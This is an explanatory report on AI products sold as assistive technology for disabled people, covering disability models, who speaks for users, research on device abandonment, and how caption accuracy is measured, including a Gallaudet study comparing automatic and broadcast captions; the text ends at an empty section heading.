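# Disability advocacy and accountability for AI systems marketed as assistive

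## What is an assistive AI system, and who speaks for its users?

Assistive AI systems are products that use artificial intelligence to help disabled people do things such as follow a conversation, read a letter, speak or use a website. A captioning app turns speech into text for someone who cannot hear it, and an image description app describes a photograph for someone who cannot see it. Companies sell these products to disabled people and to the employers, broadcasters, schools and public agencies that have to serve them. Advocates, many of them disabled themselves, argue with both sellers and buyers about how well the products work and what happens to people who rely on one when it is wrong.

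People already use these products in everyday life. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind and found that 79% of blind and low-vision respondents used AI to describe images or read text to them. Of the deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents who used AI captions, 54% did so at least once a day, but that group had only 54 people (so about 29 daily users).

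### The legal definition and three kinds of sale

US law defines assistive technology devices broadly. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the federal assistive technology programme cover any item, piece of equipment or product system, whether bought off the shelf or customised, that is "used to increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities" of disabled people. The wording dates from a 1988 act. The special education law's definition, quoted in the ECTA Center's *Federal Definitions of Assistive Technology*, is nearly identical but excludes surgically implanted medical devices. The exclusion covers a cochlear implant but not a captioning app on a pupil's tablet.

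Under this definition, a product becomes an assistive device once a disabled person uses it as one, even if its makers never intended it for disabled people. This is sensible, since many of the most useful tools began that way. But the definition does not require sellers to show that a product improves anyone's capabilities, so the label "assistive" is no evidence of quality. The label also covers products that reach disabled people by three different routes.

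Some companies build products for disabled people from the start, such as Proloquo2Go, an app that speaks for people who cannot rely on their own voice. The customer is the disabled person, or a parent or school acting for them, so a product that fails its users has no other customers to sustain it. The U.S. Code also recognises services that go with such devices, including fitting, repair, training and an evaluation of what the person needs in their usual surroundings. Downloaded apps usually come without these services.

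Other tools are mainstream products that disabled people have come to rely on, such as captions in Zoom and on YouTube, and general chatbots that can describe a photo. In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, some respondents named ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices for general use, as their communication aid. The people who depend most on such a product may be a small part of its market. In the same survey, 54 of the 842 people who used AI captions were deaf or hard of hearing. If a company tunes its captions for the average user, it mostly serves people who can catch errors by listening.

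In the remaining case, the buyer is an organisation with a duty to provide access. A retailer pays for software marketed as making its website accessible, or a university replaces human captioners with automatic captions. The disabled person did not choose the product and encounters it only when using the website or attending the lecture. The buyer can be satisfied with a product that the user finds useless, because the buyer wanted to be able to say that access was in place.

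The same captioning software can be sold through all three routes, so the categories depend on how a system is sold rather than on its technology. The route matters because anyone assessing an assistive AI system has to ask whether it works for the intended user and who is accountable when it does not. A deaf person who pays for an app can judge for herself whether it works and cancel the subscription if it doesn't. When her employer has bought the captions, she notices the errors but someone else signed the contract, which makes it much harder to establish who is accountable.

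### What goes in and what comes out

Five types of product account for most of the argument.

AI captioning uses automatic speech recognition (ASR) software to turn speech from a microphone or recording into text on a screen, usually a little behind the speaker. The older alternative is a trained human captioner, who costs far more and must be booked in advance, but can note laughter or ask a speaker to slow down.

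An image description system takes a photograph, a video or the live view from a phone camera, often with a question such as "What is in this can?" A multimodal model, which is an AI model that accepts images or sound as well as text, generates a written answer. A blind user hears the answer through a screen reader, which is software that speaks the text on a screen, or reads it on a braille display.

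Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) refers to the tools and methods that people use to support or replace speech. An AAC app turns typed letters, or words and symbols that the user picks from a grid, into spoken sentences. AI predicts what the user is about to say, which saves typing, and generates the voice.

Sign language translation systems work in two directions. Some turn video of a person signing, or readings from sensor gloves, into text or speech in a language such as English. Others turn text or speech into signing, usually performed by an animated figure.

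An overlay is a script that a website's owner adds to a finished site. As the browser loads a page, the overlay adds machine-written descriptions to images that had none, labels to unmarked buttons, and often a panel for changing contrast or text size. It does not change the site's own code.

### Two ways to judge a captioning app

Whether a captioning app works depends on what problem it is supposed to solve, and two accounts of disability define that problem differently. On the medical model, a disabled person's difficulties come from their body or mind, while on the social model they come from the way other people have arranged buildings, jobs and conversations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* observes that hardly anyone defends the medical model outright, though doctors and philosophers often adopt parts of it without reflection. The social model can be traced to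 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British group of disabled people, which told a meeting in 1975 that "it is society which disables physically impaired people," a line disability scholars still quote. The record of that meeting, UPIAS and the Disability Alliance's *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), distinguishes impairment, the bodily condition, from disability, the exclusion that society adds to it.

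In a discussion published as *Centering Disability Rights in US Tech Policy 35 Years After ADA* (Aboulafia, 2025), the law professor Blake Reid recalled that deaf people could follow silent films on equal terms and that deaf actors worked in them. When the studios brought in sound, deaf people lost both the entertainment and the jobs. On the medical model, they could not follow the new films because they could not hear, though their hearing had not changed. On the social model, the cause was the studios' decision to put the story into the soundtrack and nowhere else, so captions fixed a fault in the films.

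A deaf person might use a captioning app in a meeting where everyone else can hear. Someone who holds the medical model sees a person missing a sense and a device that makes up for it. They would naturally judge whether the app works by how many of the spoken words reach the screen, and how fast.

Someone who holds the social model of disability looks first at how the meeting is run. Its members have chosen to do everything by fast, overlapping speech, and the captioning app may leave that unchanged while giving the deaf member one more thing to set up, charge and watch. Accuracy still matters, but so does whether the others wait for the captions to catch up and whether she gets a chance to speak.

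The best evidence for taking the wider test seriously comes from *Social, Environmental, and Technical* (McDonnell, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews in 2020 with 15 deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users. One participant's colleagues had worked out hand signals for slowing down, speaking up and spelling out unusual words. Another's manager paused between topics so that he could join in. A student whose classmates talked over one another sometimes gave up and went home to wait for the transcript. Eight of the 15 preferred not to use their voices. Captions at best helped them follow a conversation, but they still had to type their replies, and the discussion might move on before they finished. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, and captioning software has improved since 2020, but even a perfect transcript would not have helped the participants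 who could not reply in time.

McDonnell and colleagues also showed participants mock-ups of different displays. Four objected to captions that only the deaf person could see, because this implied that she was the one who needed fixing. Six thought a shared screen would put people on a more equal footing. Others liked the privacy of their own device. A product team that wanted to follow the social model would therefore still have to choose a display, and its users would disagree about which one.

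*EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes a system in which hearing conversation partners correct live captions of a deaf or hard-of-hearing person's speech. This shifts some of the work to hearing people, as a social-model advocate would want. But participants in the study were reluctant to impose on people they did not know well, and some worried that a wrong correction would attribute to them something they had not said.

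Neither model is enough to decide what to buy. Critics of the social model say that its strong versions understate the effects of impairment itself. Chronic pain, for example, can persist even in a well-designed building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cautions that knowing what causes a disadvantage does not establish the best way to remove it. Even if the meeting is at fault, the app may be the quickest help available.

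Some deaf people write "Deaf" with a capital D because they identify with a community that has its own language and customs. The scholar Harlan Lane likened that identity to an ethnicity. On this view, a hearing person who cannot sign has as much of a communication problem as a Deaf person who cannot hear. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) argues along similar lines that sign language gloves and translation software tend to leave Deaf people with the work of fitting in among the hearing. Better accuracy would not answer this criticism, because it concerns what designers are trying to achieve.

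### Who speaks for the users

When the users of a product disagree about what it is for, it matters whom a company or government consults. At the 1975 meeting, UPIAS and the Disability Alliance argued about who should speak for disabled people. They agreed that disabled people should control their own lives, but the Alliance was an umbrella body that campaigned on incomes, and some thirty experts had worked out its proposals before it had a constitution. Vic Finkelstein of UPIAS said that organising experts to speak for disabled people could only entrench their position. Peter Townsend, for the Alliance, replied that a united front stopped the government from playing one disability body off against another. He said the experts were a way "to give dignity to an exchange of correspondence with the Prime Minister." Both sides included organisations run by disabled people. One of the Alliance's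 speakers represented Britain's National Federation of the Blind, which he described as an organisation of blind people and not for them, and he saw no contradiction in belonging to both the Federation and the Alliance.

The distinction between organisations "of" and "for" disabled people has since entered international guidance. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 7* (2018) counts an organisation as representative only if disabled people lead, direct and govern it and make up a clear majority of its members. The committee wants governments to give the views of these disabled people's organisations priority over those of charities and other service providers, which may put their own interests ahead of disabled people's rights. It also accepts a role for relatives' groups, particularly where people with intellectual disabilities or dementia want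 their families' support, but that role is to help the disabled person speak.

In the United States, the National Federation of the Blind gets its mandate from members, who vote on resolutions at its convention. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) lists sixteen resolutions passed in Austin in July 2026, including one on AI-powered screening of job applicants and one on AI tools that write software. Its *2024 Resolutions* (2024) had already addressed the possible regulation of AI in visual interpretation. Anyone can read the resolutions, and members who dislike one can vote against it the next year. The federation says that it represents the collective experience of blind Americans, but a second national body, the American Council of the Blind, also has its members vote on resolutions. Its *ACB Resolutions* describes those votes as the primary directive to its board and staff. A company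 that has consulted only one of these organisations has therefore not consulted organised blind people as a whole.

Charities do not speak for disabled people just because they have long experience, large staffs or many disabled employees. At its 2025 convention, the National Federation of the Blind (2025) passed a resolution on the lack of DeafBlind leadership at Helen Keller Services, a charity that serves DeafBlind people.

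Companies also recruit disabled advisers and testers. These recruits can catch real faults and may see a product months before any outside organisation does, but the company picks them and decides what to show them. Maitreya Shah of the American Association of People with Disabilities, a US advocacy group that works across all disabilities, told Aboulafia that firms often develop a product first and approach disabled people afterwards to test it. Cynthia Bennett, a research scientist at Google, said in the same conversation that conflicts of interest can arise when industry sets the rules. Newman-Griffis and colleagues criticise designers for treating disability as one thing and asking whichever disabled user is available, so that a blind tester's approval is taken to cover people with quite different needs.

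Individual users know best how a product works in daily use, but they have no mandate to speak for other users. Their preferences can also differ from those of organised advocates. McDonnell and colleagues note that many in the Deaf community oppose replacing human captioners with automatic captions. Yet several participants in their study said that automatic captions had let them into meetings and social gatherings they would otherwise have struggled to join. One Deaf woman, whose remote interpreters had become too slow, was glad to have captions and a text chat to fall back on. An employer who cites her experience as grounds for cancelling the human captioner is making a different choice on someone else's behalf, because she was choosing for herself when the better service had failed.

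## Why do people stop using assistive technology?

Researchers call it abandonment when someone acquires an assistive technology and then stops using it. An abandoned device often means wasted money and a person who still lacks the help they wanted. Most of the research concerns wheelchairs, canes, hearing aids and magnifiers, and much of it is decades old. Almost nobody has measured abandonment of AI products, so anyone predicting whether people will still use a captioning app in a year has to rely on studies of older hardware.

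### The 1993 survey and its four predictors

*Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993), a survey that later researchers still rely on, asked 227 adults with various disabilities how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices performed and whether they still used them. Respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. This is a percentage of devices, not people, so someone who owned three devices and gave up one would add one abandoned device out of three. Respondents gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and they were most likely to stop using a device in the first year or after five years. Perhaps those who stopped early had the wrong device from the start, while those who stopped later had worn theirs out or had themselves changed, but a single survey cannot confirm that.

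People were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when selecting it, if they had obtained it easily, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018) point out in *Assistive Technology Abandonment* that changed needs were the factor most strongly associated with abandonment.

People are more likely to abandon devices that were easy to get, which is surprising because easy access sounds like a good thing. A likely explanation is that when a device is easy to get, nobody checks whether it suits the person. But longer forms and waiting lists would not necessarily help. People who fight for months to get a wheelchair may be the ones who need it most, and they would keep using it however they got it.

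### Rates from 17% to 78%

Riemer-Reiss and Wacker (1999), in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, interviewed 53 students by telephone. The students had experience with 134 devices and had abandoned 51. Later writers have divided 51 by 134 and quoted an abandonment rate of 38%.

That is right only if the 134 devices include the abandoned ones, and they probably don't. Four students used a wheelchair and six had given one up, so the count of wheelchairs in use must leave out the abandoned ones. The devices listed as in use add up to 130, close to the 134. If all 134 were still in use, the students had abandoned 51 of 185 devices, or about 28%, which is close to the 1993 figure. Only 20% of eligible students took part, and because the interviews were by telephone, students who could not hear well on the phone had a reason not to take part. None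 of the 53 students interviewed reported abandoning a hearing device.

The abandonment rate of up to 78% quoted for hearing aids is probably a number from the 1990s that writers have repeated ever since. Petrie and colleagues take it from a 1996 book and a 1999 conference paper. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) calls the figure contemporary but cites a 2005 edition of the same book. The figure is also the highest rate anyone reported, so it should not be quoted as the typical rate today. The evidence on why people give up hearing aids is better. *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids* (Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies covering 12,696 people. Those with more severe hearing loss, and those who needed the aid in daily life, tended to keep using it, while people who rejected one commonly saw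 too little benefit.

Some newer studies report lower abandonment rates, though from narrow samples. *Abandonment of assistive products* (2018) found a rate of 19.38% in interviews with users of one rehabilitation centre. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite another 2018 study, in which patients of a low-vision clinic had abandoned 17% of their magnifiers, filters and similar devices after three months. The rate would presumably have been higher after a year.

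Children with custom-made devices may be more likely to stop using them. Swisa and colleagues studied 27 children and young adults in 2026 and found that 37% had abandoned their device, according to Omnicuris, a medical education service. That is ten people, and one more or fewer would change the rate by almost four percentage points. Many of the ten stopped within the first year, which fits the early peak in abandonment that Phillips and Zhao found.

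### Good reasons for stopping

Researchers also disagree about what counts as abandonment. Barak Ventura and colleagues define it as not using a device or replacing it with a different type of device. By this definition, a blind person who swaps a handheld colour detector for a phone app has abandoned the detector, even though she can still identify colours and has one less device to carry. Petrie and colleagues call such replacements, and cases in which the need has ended, a "good" type of abandonment and leave them out of their discussion.

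*Tracking mobility-related assistive technology in an outcomes study* (2008) followed 139 people for whom hospital staff had recommended a cane, crutches, a walker or a wheelchair. Interviewers spoke to them about five and a half weeks after they went home and again some 23 weeks later. By then only 23.3% still relied mainly on the aid they had started with. The other 77% is not an abandonment rate, because it would include someone who had moved from a walker to a cane as her balance improved as well as someone whose walker was too wide for his bathroom door.

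Interviews do not always separate people who stopped using a device because they recovered from people who stopped for other reasons. In *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (2026), nine of the ten participants had used standing frames or supports during inpatient rehabilitation, and none used one after discharge. Their reasons included recovery and the equipment's price and bulk, and one person still needed the equipment but could not get it. The researchers recorded these reasons together, so nobody can tell how many of the nine stopped because they had recovered.

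People may stop using a work tool because they no longer need it or because it no longer suits them. One participant in *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* (2025) used a tool to practise eye contact and social behaviour, and stopped after learning all it could teach. Another gave up a different tool because "the updates made it less user-friendly for my needs." A count of abandoned devices would not distinguish between these cases. Some evidence suggests that stopping can also reflect confidence. *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (2026) reports that people with a strong relationship with their therapists did not always keep using their devices, and cautiously suggests that more empowered users may feel freer to decide for themselves.

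People may stop using a device for good reasons, or keep using one that does not work for them. *Minor Resistance* (Hsueh, Van Dusen et al., 2025) reports an eight-month study of a Seattle non-profit that lends devices to disabled people, most of them from low-income immigrant and refugee families and other families of colour. Most communication devices are designed for people whose main language is English, and many of these families spoke little or none, so leaving a device unused could be a sensible choice. The paper also cites earlier research in which circumstances forced people to keep using technology that was unusable for them.

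That second point applies to any worker whose employer provides only AI captions. She will probably keep them on however bad they are, because without them she could follow nothing, so her usage record would look like a loyal customer's.

### Asking people while it happens

Most research on why people abandon assistive devices relies on memory. Petrie and colleagues complain that professionals often treat the absence of abandonment as proof that they chose the right device. When someone gives a device up, the only record is usually a narrative account, sometimes written long afterwards. For example, a woman who stopped using a walker last year may remember it as useless, when she managed well with it indoors and gave up after several bad trips on the bus. If her therapist had known about those trips at the time, a lighter model might have solved the problem.

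Petrie and colleagues therefore want real-time data on mobility aids, collected over weeks or months. Sensors would record when a person uses the aid, and a phone app would send a short questionnaire seven times a day, at unpredictable times at least an hour apart. The questions cover what the person was just doing, whether they were using the aid, whether it was giving them trouble, and then their mood and tiredness. Answering should take no more than two minutes each time. Another app lets people describe a problem when it occurs.

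The questions about tiredness are useful because some needs vary within a day. A person with dyslexia may need more help with spelling in the evening than in the morning, and a single interview months later would not show this.

At the time of publication, Petrie and colleagues had only piloted the apps and had no findings on abandonment. In the pilot, phones in power-saving mode delayed or blocked some of the questionnaires. The researchers also sensibly want to keep retrospective interviews, because someone who gave up a device months ago has little reason to answer seven questionnaires a day about it.

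For AI products, some of this data would be easy to collect, because a seller can usually see when someone opens an app. Barak Ventura and colleagues call for analyses of such usage logs and for studies that follow users over time. If a blind user stopped opening an app because it had misread a letter from her bank, the log would show only when she stopped, and someone would still have to ask her why.

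### The predictors applied to AI tools

Barak Ventura and colleagues describe many of the current claims about AI and abandonment as hypotheses. Applying the 1993 predictors to AI tools is also an inference, because Phillips and Zhao surveyed owners of equipment that did not use AI models.

A free app takes a minute to download, usually with no evaluation or training. The 1993 evidence suggests that many people will stop using something so easy to get early on. But someone who deletes an app after an afternoon has lost only that afternoon, whereas an insurer may see an unused wheelchair as a wasted investment and, as Barak Ventura and colleagues warn, refuse to pay for another device. A high dropout rate for a free app could therefore do less harm than a much lower one for wheelchairs, so comparing the two percentages would be misleading.

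People who pick their own AI apps have had a say in the choice, so on that predictor they should be less likely to abandon them. The risk is greater when an employer or a school picks the product. Consulting disabled people during design may also help, but Phillips and Zhao's finding is about choosing a device for a particular person, and a well-designed product can still be wrong for that person.

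Poor performance can lead people to stop using a device, but some AI tools may keep their users partly because the users cannot see the errors. Meta's smart glasses can describe what is in front of the wearer, but Barak Ventura and colleagues report that the glasses need a stable internet connection for their AI features and struggle with complex or unfamiliar objects in varied lighting. A wearer who gets no answer in a shop will notice, and may leave the glasses at home next time. Wrong answers can be harder to detect. A wheelchair user notices at once if the chair pulls to the left, but a blind person may keep trusting a confident but wrong description because nothing in it sounds wrong.

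Changed needs are the strongest predictor of abandonment, and they are also where AI looks most promising. The Cerebral Palsy Alliance's *Assistive Technology Innovation Survey Report* (2026) notes that people often discard assistive technology after limited use because it cannot adapt to them. A general multimodal model might adapt better. Someone losing their sight to macular degeneration could use it at first to read the small print on a medicine bottle and later to read whole letters, without buying or learning a new device. If that proves common, abandonment could fall, but no one has yet followed users for long enough to find out.

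People may also stop using an AI tool because the product changes, even if they haven't. A cane in 1993 stayed the same from day to day, but the seller of an AI app can replace its model overnight without asking. A user who had learned which questions got reliable answers then has to start again. The closest evidence is the autistic worker who gave up a tool after its updates, though that is one person's account and concerns software updates in general.

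People may also stop using a product that still suits them because they can no longer afford it. A subscription app may stop working when the user stops paying, unlike a wheelchair that is paid off. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which about 40% of assistive technology users said they or their families were the main source of funding. People in that position may have to drop an app they like when its price rises or their income falls.

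### When the maker ends the product

People sometimes stop using assistive technology because its maker discontinues it. Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, an app that turned outdoor routes and nearby places into sound to help blind people find their way, but kept Seeing AI, its app for describing images and reading text. Barak Ventura and colleagues say that both apps had strong community support, and some users relied on Soundscape outdoors. They list a community version of Soundscape among current navigation tools, but don't report how many users switched to it or how those users managed in the meantime.

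Toyota spent nearly $300 million on BLAID, a body-worn device meant to fill the gaps left by canes, guide dogs and basic GPS, and cancelled it before release, so nobody had come to depend on it. But Barak Ventura and colleagues argue that such stop-start investment by large companies puts pressure on smaller ones, whose products might have served blind people better.

Unlike a cane, which can outlast the firm that made it, an AI product that runs on its seller's servers stops working for everyone at once when the seller switches them off, including the people it served best. None of the 1993 predictors covers this, because they describe why users decide to stop, and here the user has not decided anything. The risk is probably greater with mainstream products, because their disabled users may be too few to keep them going. Before depending on an app, a user or school would do well to ask what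 will still work if the seller drops it.

### Downloads, ratings and lasting use

Download counts are easy to collect, but they show how many people acquired an app, not how many kept using it. Suppose 10,000 people download an image description app, 2,000 are still using it after a month and 500 after a year. The download count will still be at least 10,000. If the seller then asks current users to rate the app, the 500 may well rate it highly, but the survey will miss the 9,500 who left.

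Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because in the study of children's devices, satisfied families were more likely to keep using the product. But a rating from the first week cannot show whether the person will want the product in the fifth month, and by then only those who kept using it are left to rate it. Surveys of current use have a similar limit. The American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey shows how many respondents used AI, but not how long any of them kept a particular app.

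Barak Ventura and colleagues propose measuring the share of people who still use a product after 30, 90 and 365 days, along with how often they complete a task, how serious the errors are and how much training they needed. Any seller with usage logs could produce the retention figures, which would be far more informative than download counts. But a blind traveller who opens an airport navigation app twice a year would look like a dropout at 30 days, even though the app may meet her needs. Sellers would also have to ask the people who left whether they had found something better or had gone back to managing without.

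## How accurate are AI captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people?

Researchers measure the accuracy of captions by comparing them with a correct transcript or asking viewers to rate them, and the two methods can give different answers. The best recent evidence comes from American television. Viewers, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, rated AI captions about as highly as the broadcasters' own, and more highly when both had their usual delay. Researchers know less about accuracy in classrooms and meetings, where speech is often harder to recognise.

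### From the microphone to the screen

A microphone picks up other sounds in the room along with the speaker's voice. If a fan is running, two people talk at once, or the speaker turns away, some words may be lost before the software processes the audio.

The ASR model then estimates which words most probably produced the sounds. It learned to do this from recordings of speech, so it works best with voices and words that were common in them. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, warn that noise, specialised vocabulary and a speaker's accent can all reduce accuracy significantly. The software can also misrecognise deaf speakers' voices, which is why EvolveCaptions has hearing partners correct the text. Unusual names are difficult because they may not have been in the training recordings,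 and the model tends to replace them with familiar words that sound the same. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, give the example of a television clip in which ASR software transcribed TikTok as "tick tock".

Live captioning software also has to display words before the speaker finishes the sentence. It may replace a word when the ones that follow make another reading more likely, and readers find these changes distracting. Waiting longer gives the software more context for choosing words and placing punctuation, but delays the caption.

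Many systems then add punctuation and capitals, and some add labels showing who is speaking. Without labels, someone reading captions of a debate may not know whether the minister or her critic made a promise. Software that recognises only speech leaves out laughter and alarms.

Finally, the captions have to reach the viewer, which takes almost no time in a video call. On television, the broadcaster's equipment inserts the captions into the signal, which then passes through other companies' systems before reaching people's homes. Thompson and colleagues point out that errors can enter along the way, so a viewer may see worse captions than the captioner or the software produced.

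### How word error rate works

The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate (WER). Someone lines up the captions with a correct transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions), the missing words (deletions) and the added words (insertions):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a pharmacist says, "Do not take this medicine with alcohol or other drugs." If the captions omit "this", one of the ten words is missing and the word error rate (WER) is 10%. If they omit "not" instead, the WER is still 10%, but the captions now read as an instruction to take the medicine with alcohol. The two errors count equally because WER is based on the number of wrong words, regardless of their meaning.

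WER is still popular because a computer can easily calculate it once it has a correct transcript. But the result depends on which differences the person calculating it chooses to ignore. If the transcript has "30" and the captions have "thirty", a strict count records an error that no reader would notice. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, scored the same ASR transcripts in 52 languages with three sets of rules for what to ignore. The average WER was 43.4%, 39.6% or 35.7%, depending on the rules. A seller could therefore report a lower error rate without improving the captions. A buyer comparing two products needs to know that both sellers used the same rules.

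Most WER calculations also remove punctuation before counting, so two systems with similar WERs can produce transcripts that are very different to read. When Kuhn and Zimmermann ran ten ASR systems on 1,000 English recordings, IBM's had a WER of 22.0% and Deepgram's 20.3%, but their punctuation error rates were 98.3% and 24.1%. The researchers made these transcripts in December 2024 and meant them only as an illustration, so the results don't show which product is better today.

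### Metrics that weigh meaning

Automated Caption Evaluation 2 (ACE2) is designed to measure how much each error would matter to a deaf or hard-of-hearing reader. A language model estimates how important the affected word is in its sentence and how much the wrong word differs in meaning from the right one. A perfect sentence scores 0, serious errors can push the score above 1, and a transcript's score is the average of its sentence scores. ACE2's ability to catch the pharmacist's missing "not" depends on whether its language model rates such a short, common word as important there. Like WER, ACE2 ignores punctuation, speaker labels and sounds.

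The NER model relies on human judgement instead. Pablo Romero-Fresco and his colleagues at the University of Roehampton designed it for respeaking, in which a person repeats a programme's words into speech recognition software. The letters stand for the three quantities in its formula, which CRTC (2016), a policy of Canada's broadcasting regulator, sets out:

NER score = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words and punctuation marks in the captions. E is the total for edition errors, where the captioner paraphrased or cut something. R is the total for recognition errors, such as "flour" for "flower". In the original model, a minor error adds 0.25 to the total, a standard error 0.5 and a serious error 1. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning adds nothing. The usual pass mark is 98.

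If the captions read "Do take this medicine with alcohol or other drugs.", they contain nine words and a full stop, so N is 10. An evaluator would presumably call the missing "not" a serious error, which gives a score of 90. If only "this" were missing, the score would be 97.5 for a minor error, or 100 if the evaluator thought no meaning was lost. The two errors therefore get different NER scores, even though the WER is the same.

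But broadcasters score whole programmes. If the missing "not" is the only error in a passage of 200 words and punctuation marks, the passage scores 99.5 and passes easily. It would still pass with four serious errors. Captions that score 98 can therefore still contain dangerous mistakes.

NER also takes a lot of work, because trained evaluators have to watch the video and judge each error. The *NER Booklet* (2025) from AI-Media, which sells captions, calls the model objective and highly repeatable. Canada's experience suggests this is true only with good training. According to CRTC (2019), evaluators in a Canadian trial produced inconsistent scores after a three-hour training session, and their scores became more consistent once Romero-Fresco had trained and certified them.

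### The Gallaudet study

Until 2026, nobody had checked NER scores against the opinions of deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. Thompson and colleagues did so at Gallaudet University in Washington, a university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. All but one of the researchers are deaf or hard of hearing.

The researchers recorded 70 clips of live television, mostly under a minute long, covering news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions. Each clip had its original broadcast captions, and AppTek, a company that supplies American broadcasters, produced a second set using automatic speech recognition (ASR). The researchers then showed both kinds of caption with and without a delay. The delayed TV captions kept their original lag, which averaged 8.5 seconds, and the delayed ASR captions arrived about two seconds late.

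The participants were 216 regular caption users, of whom 58% identified as deaf, 13% as hearing, and most of the rest as hard of hearing. Each watched 16 clips, four in each condition, and rated the quality of the captions and their own understanding from 1 to 7. Eighty-six people took the survey a second time with different clips, bringing the total to 4,832 rated viewings. To screen out impostors, the researchers held a short video interview with everyone who signed up online.

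| | TV captions | ASR captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WER (lower is better) | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Mean ACE2 (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Mean NER (higher is better) | 95.28 | 94.34 |
| Transcripts scoring 98 or more on NER | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Quality rating without delay | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality rating with delay | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Understanding without delay | 5.65 | 5.70 |
| Understanding with delay | 4.74 | 5.49 |
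| Correlation of WER with quality rating | −0.687 | −0.390 |
| Correlation of ACE2 with quality rating | −0.631 | −0.291 |
| Correlation of NER with quality rating | 0.647 | 0.383 |

Without delay, viewers' ratings of the two kinds of caption differed by only about a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. With delay, viewers rated the ASR captions more than a point higher. Since they had not clearly preferred the ASR text without delay, the captions probably scored higher because they arrived sooner.

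That advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers set the two-second ASR delay themselves. If much of the usual lag comes from a broadcaster's own equipment, ASR captions sent through the same equipment will be late too. Thompson and colleagues want the whole chain checked for steps that add delay, which they think would help viewers sooner than better accuracy metrics would.

TV captions often dropped whole stretches of speech, while automatic speech recognition (ASR) captions tended to lack speaker labels, get punctuation and names wrong, or describe sounds incorrectly. ASR did much better than TV captions on financial programmes, with a word error rate of 9.8% against 44.6%.

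The study suggests that one good ASR system matched the captions American viewers were already getting, which often weren't very good. It does not show that ASR is as good as a skilled human captioner. Most of the TV captions were probably written by humans, but some may have come from ASR, and only the broadcasters know which. The researchers could not record any channels that used one leading human captioning company. They also used only one ASR supplier, and their participants had more formal education than the US population as a whole.

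### Why the metrics mislead

A correlation of −1 would mean that viewers' ratings fell exactly in step with rising WER, and 0 would mean no relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the metric accounts for. WER accounted for about 47% of the differences in ratings between clips with TV captions. For ASR captions it accounted for about 15%, so most of the differences in ratings came from something WER doesn't measure.

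Part of this gap could arise because ASR clips varied less in WER than TV clips did, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. But this cannot explain the result for NER, where ASR clips varied more than TV clips and the correlation was still much lower.

WER also favoured ASR over the TV captions. By that measure ASR made half as many errors, but viewers did not find its captions twice as good. A likely reason is that human captioners shorten sentences when people speak fast, and WER counts every omitted word as an error, even if the meaning survives. NER slightly favoured the TV captions, penalising ASR more than viewers did. For example, it deducts points for missing speaker labels, which may matter less in a short clip where the speaker's face is on screen.

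None of the three metrics accounts for delay, so captions could score 100 on NER and still appear well after the words are spoken. Viewers rated TV clips lower as the lag increased. The drop was especially large among hard-of-hearing viewers, who rated TV captions about two points lower with the delay than without it. Many of them listen while they read, so late captions interfere with listening. One participant preferred "incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words" to better ones that lagged.

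### Broadcasters and deaf organisations

US broadcasters say that ASR captions are as accurate as human captions or more so, and the WER figures from Gallaudet support this claim. Cost is another reason to switch, particularly for small stations. When Canada was revising its rules in 2019, a group of independent stations told the CRTC that speech recognition saved money but might not reach a NER score of 98 in the short term. They asked for a pass mark of 97 for four years. By contrast, an engineer at Dougall Media, a Canadian broadcaster, writes in TV Technology's *ENCO enCaption Proves a Versatile Problem-Solver for Dougall Media* that he chose automated captioning partly because it could more easily meet the regulator's minimum for accuracy. The article is a case study for the product he bought, so it is weak evidence of how well the product works.

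Deaf organisations in the US have complained for years about captions on live television. In 2019 a coalition including TDI, a deaf and hard-of-hearing advocacy group, and the National Association of the Deaf petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. The coalition said viewers routinely reported serious problems with accuracy, timing, completeness and placement. It asked for guidance on automatic speech recognition (ASR) and, as Next TV's *Broadcast, Cable Seek FCC Extension of Closed Captioning Comments* reported, "objective, technology-neutral metrics" for caption quality. It did not ask for a ban on ASR, and acknowledged that the technology could improve captions in some ways.

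Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that deaf people's low opinion of ASR is partly out of date because the technology has improved. But deaf organisations are complaining about the captions people receive at home, and the Gallaudet findings support them. About 52% of participants said they were somewhat or very frustrated with live captions, and only 23% were satisfied. A broadcaster's software can have a lower WER than the old captions and still give viewers poor captions.

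The study also creates a problem for the petition, because none of the three metrics tested treated human and automatic captions alike, as a technology-neutral metric would. If the FCC required a low word error rate, broadcasters could meet the target by switching to automatic captions that viewers would rate no higher.

### What regulators measure

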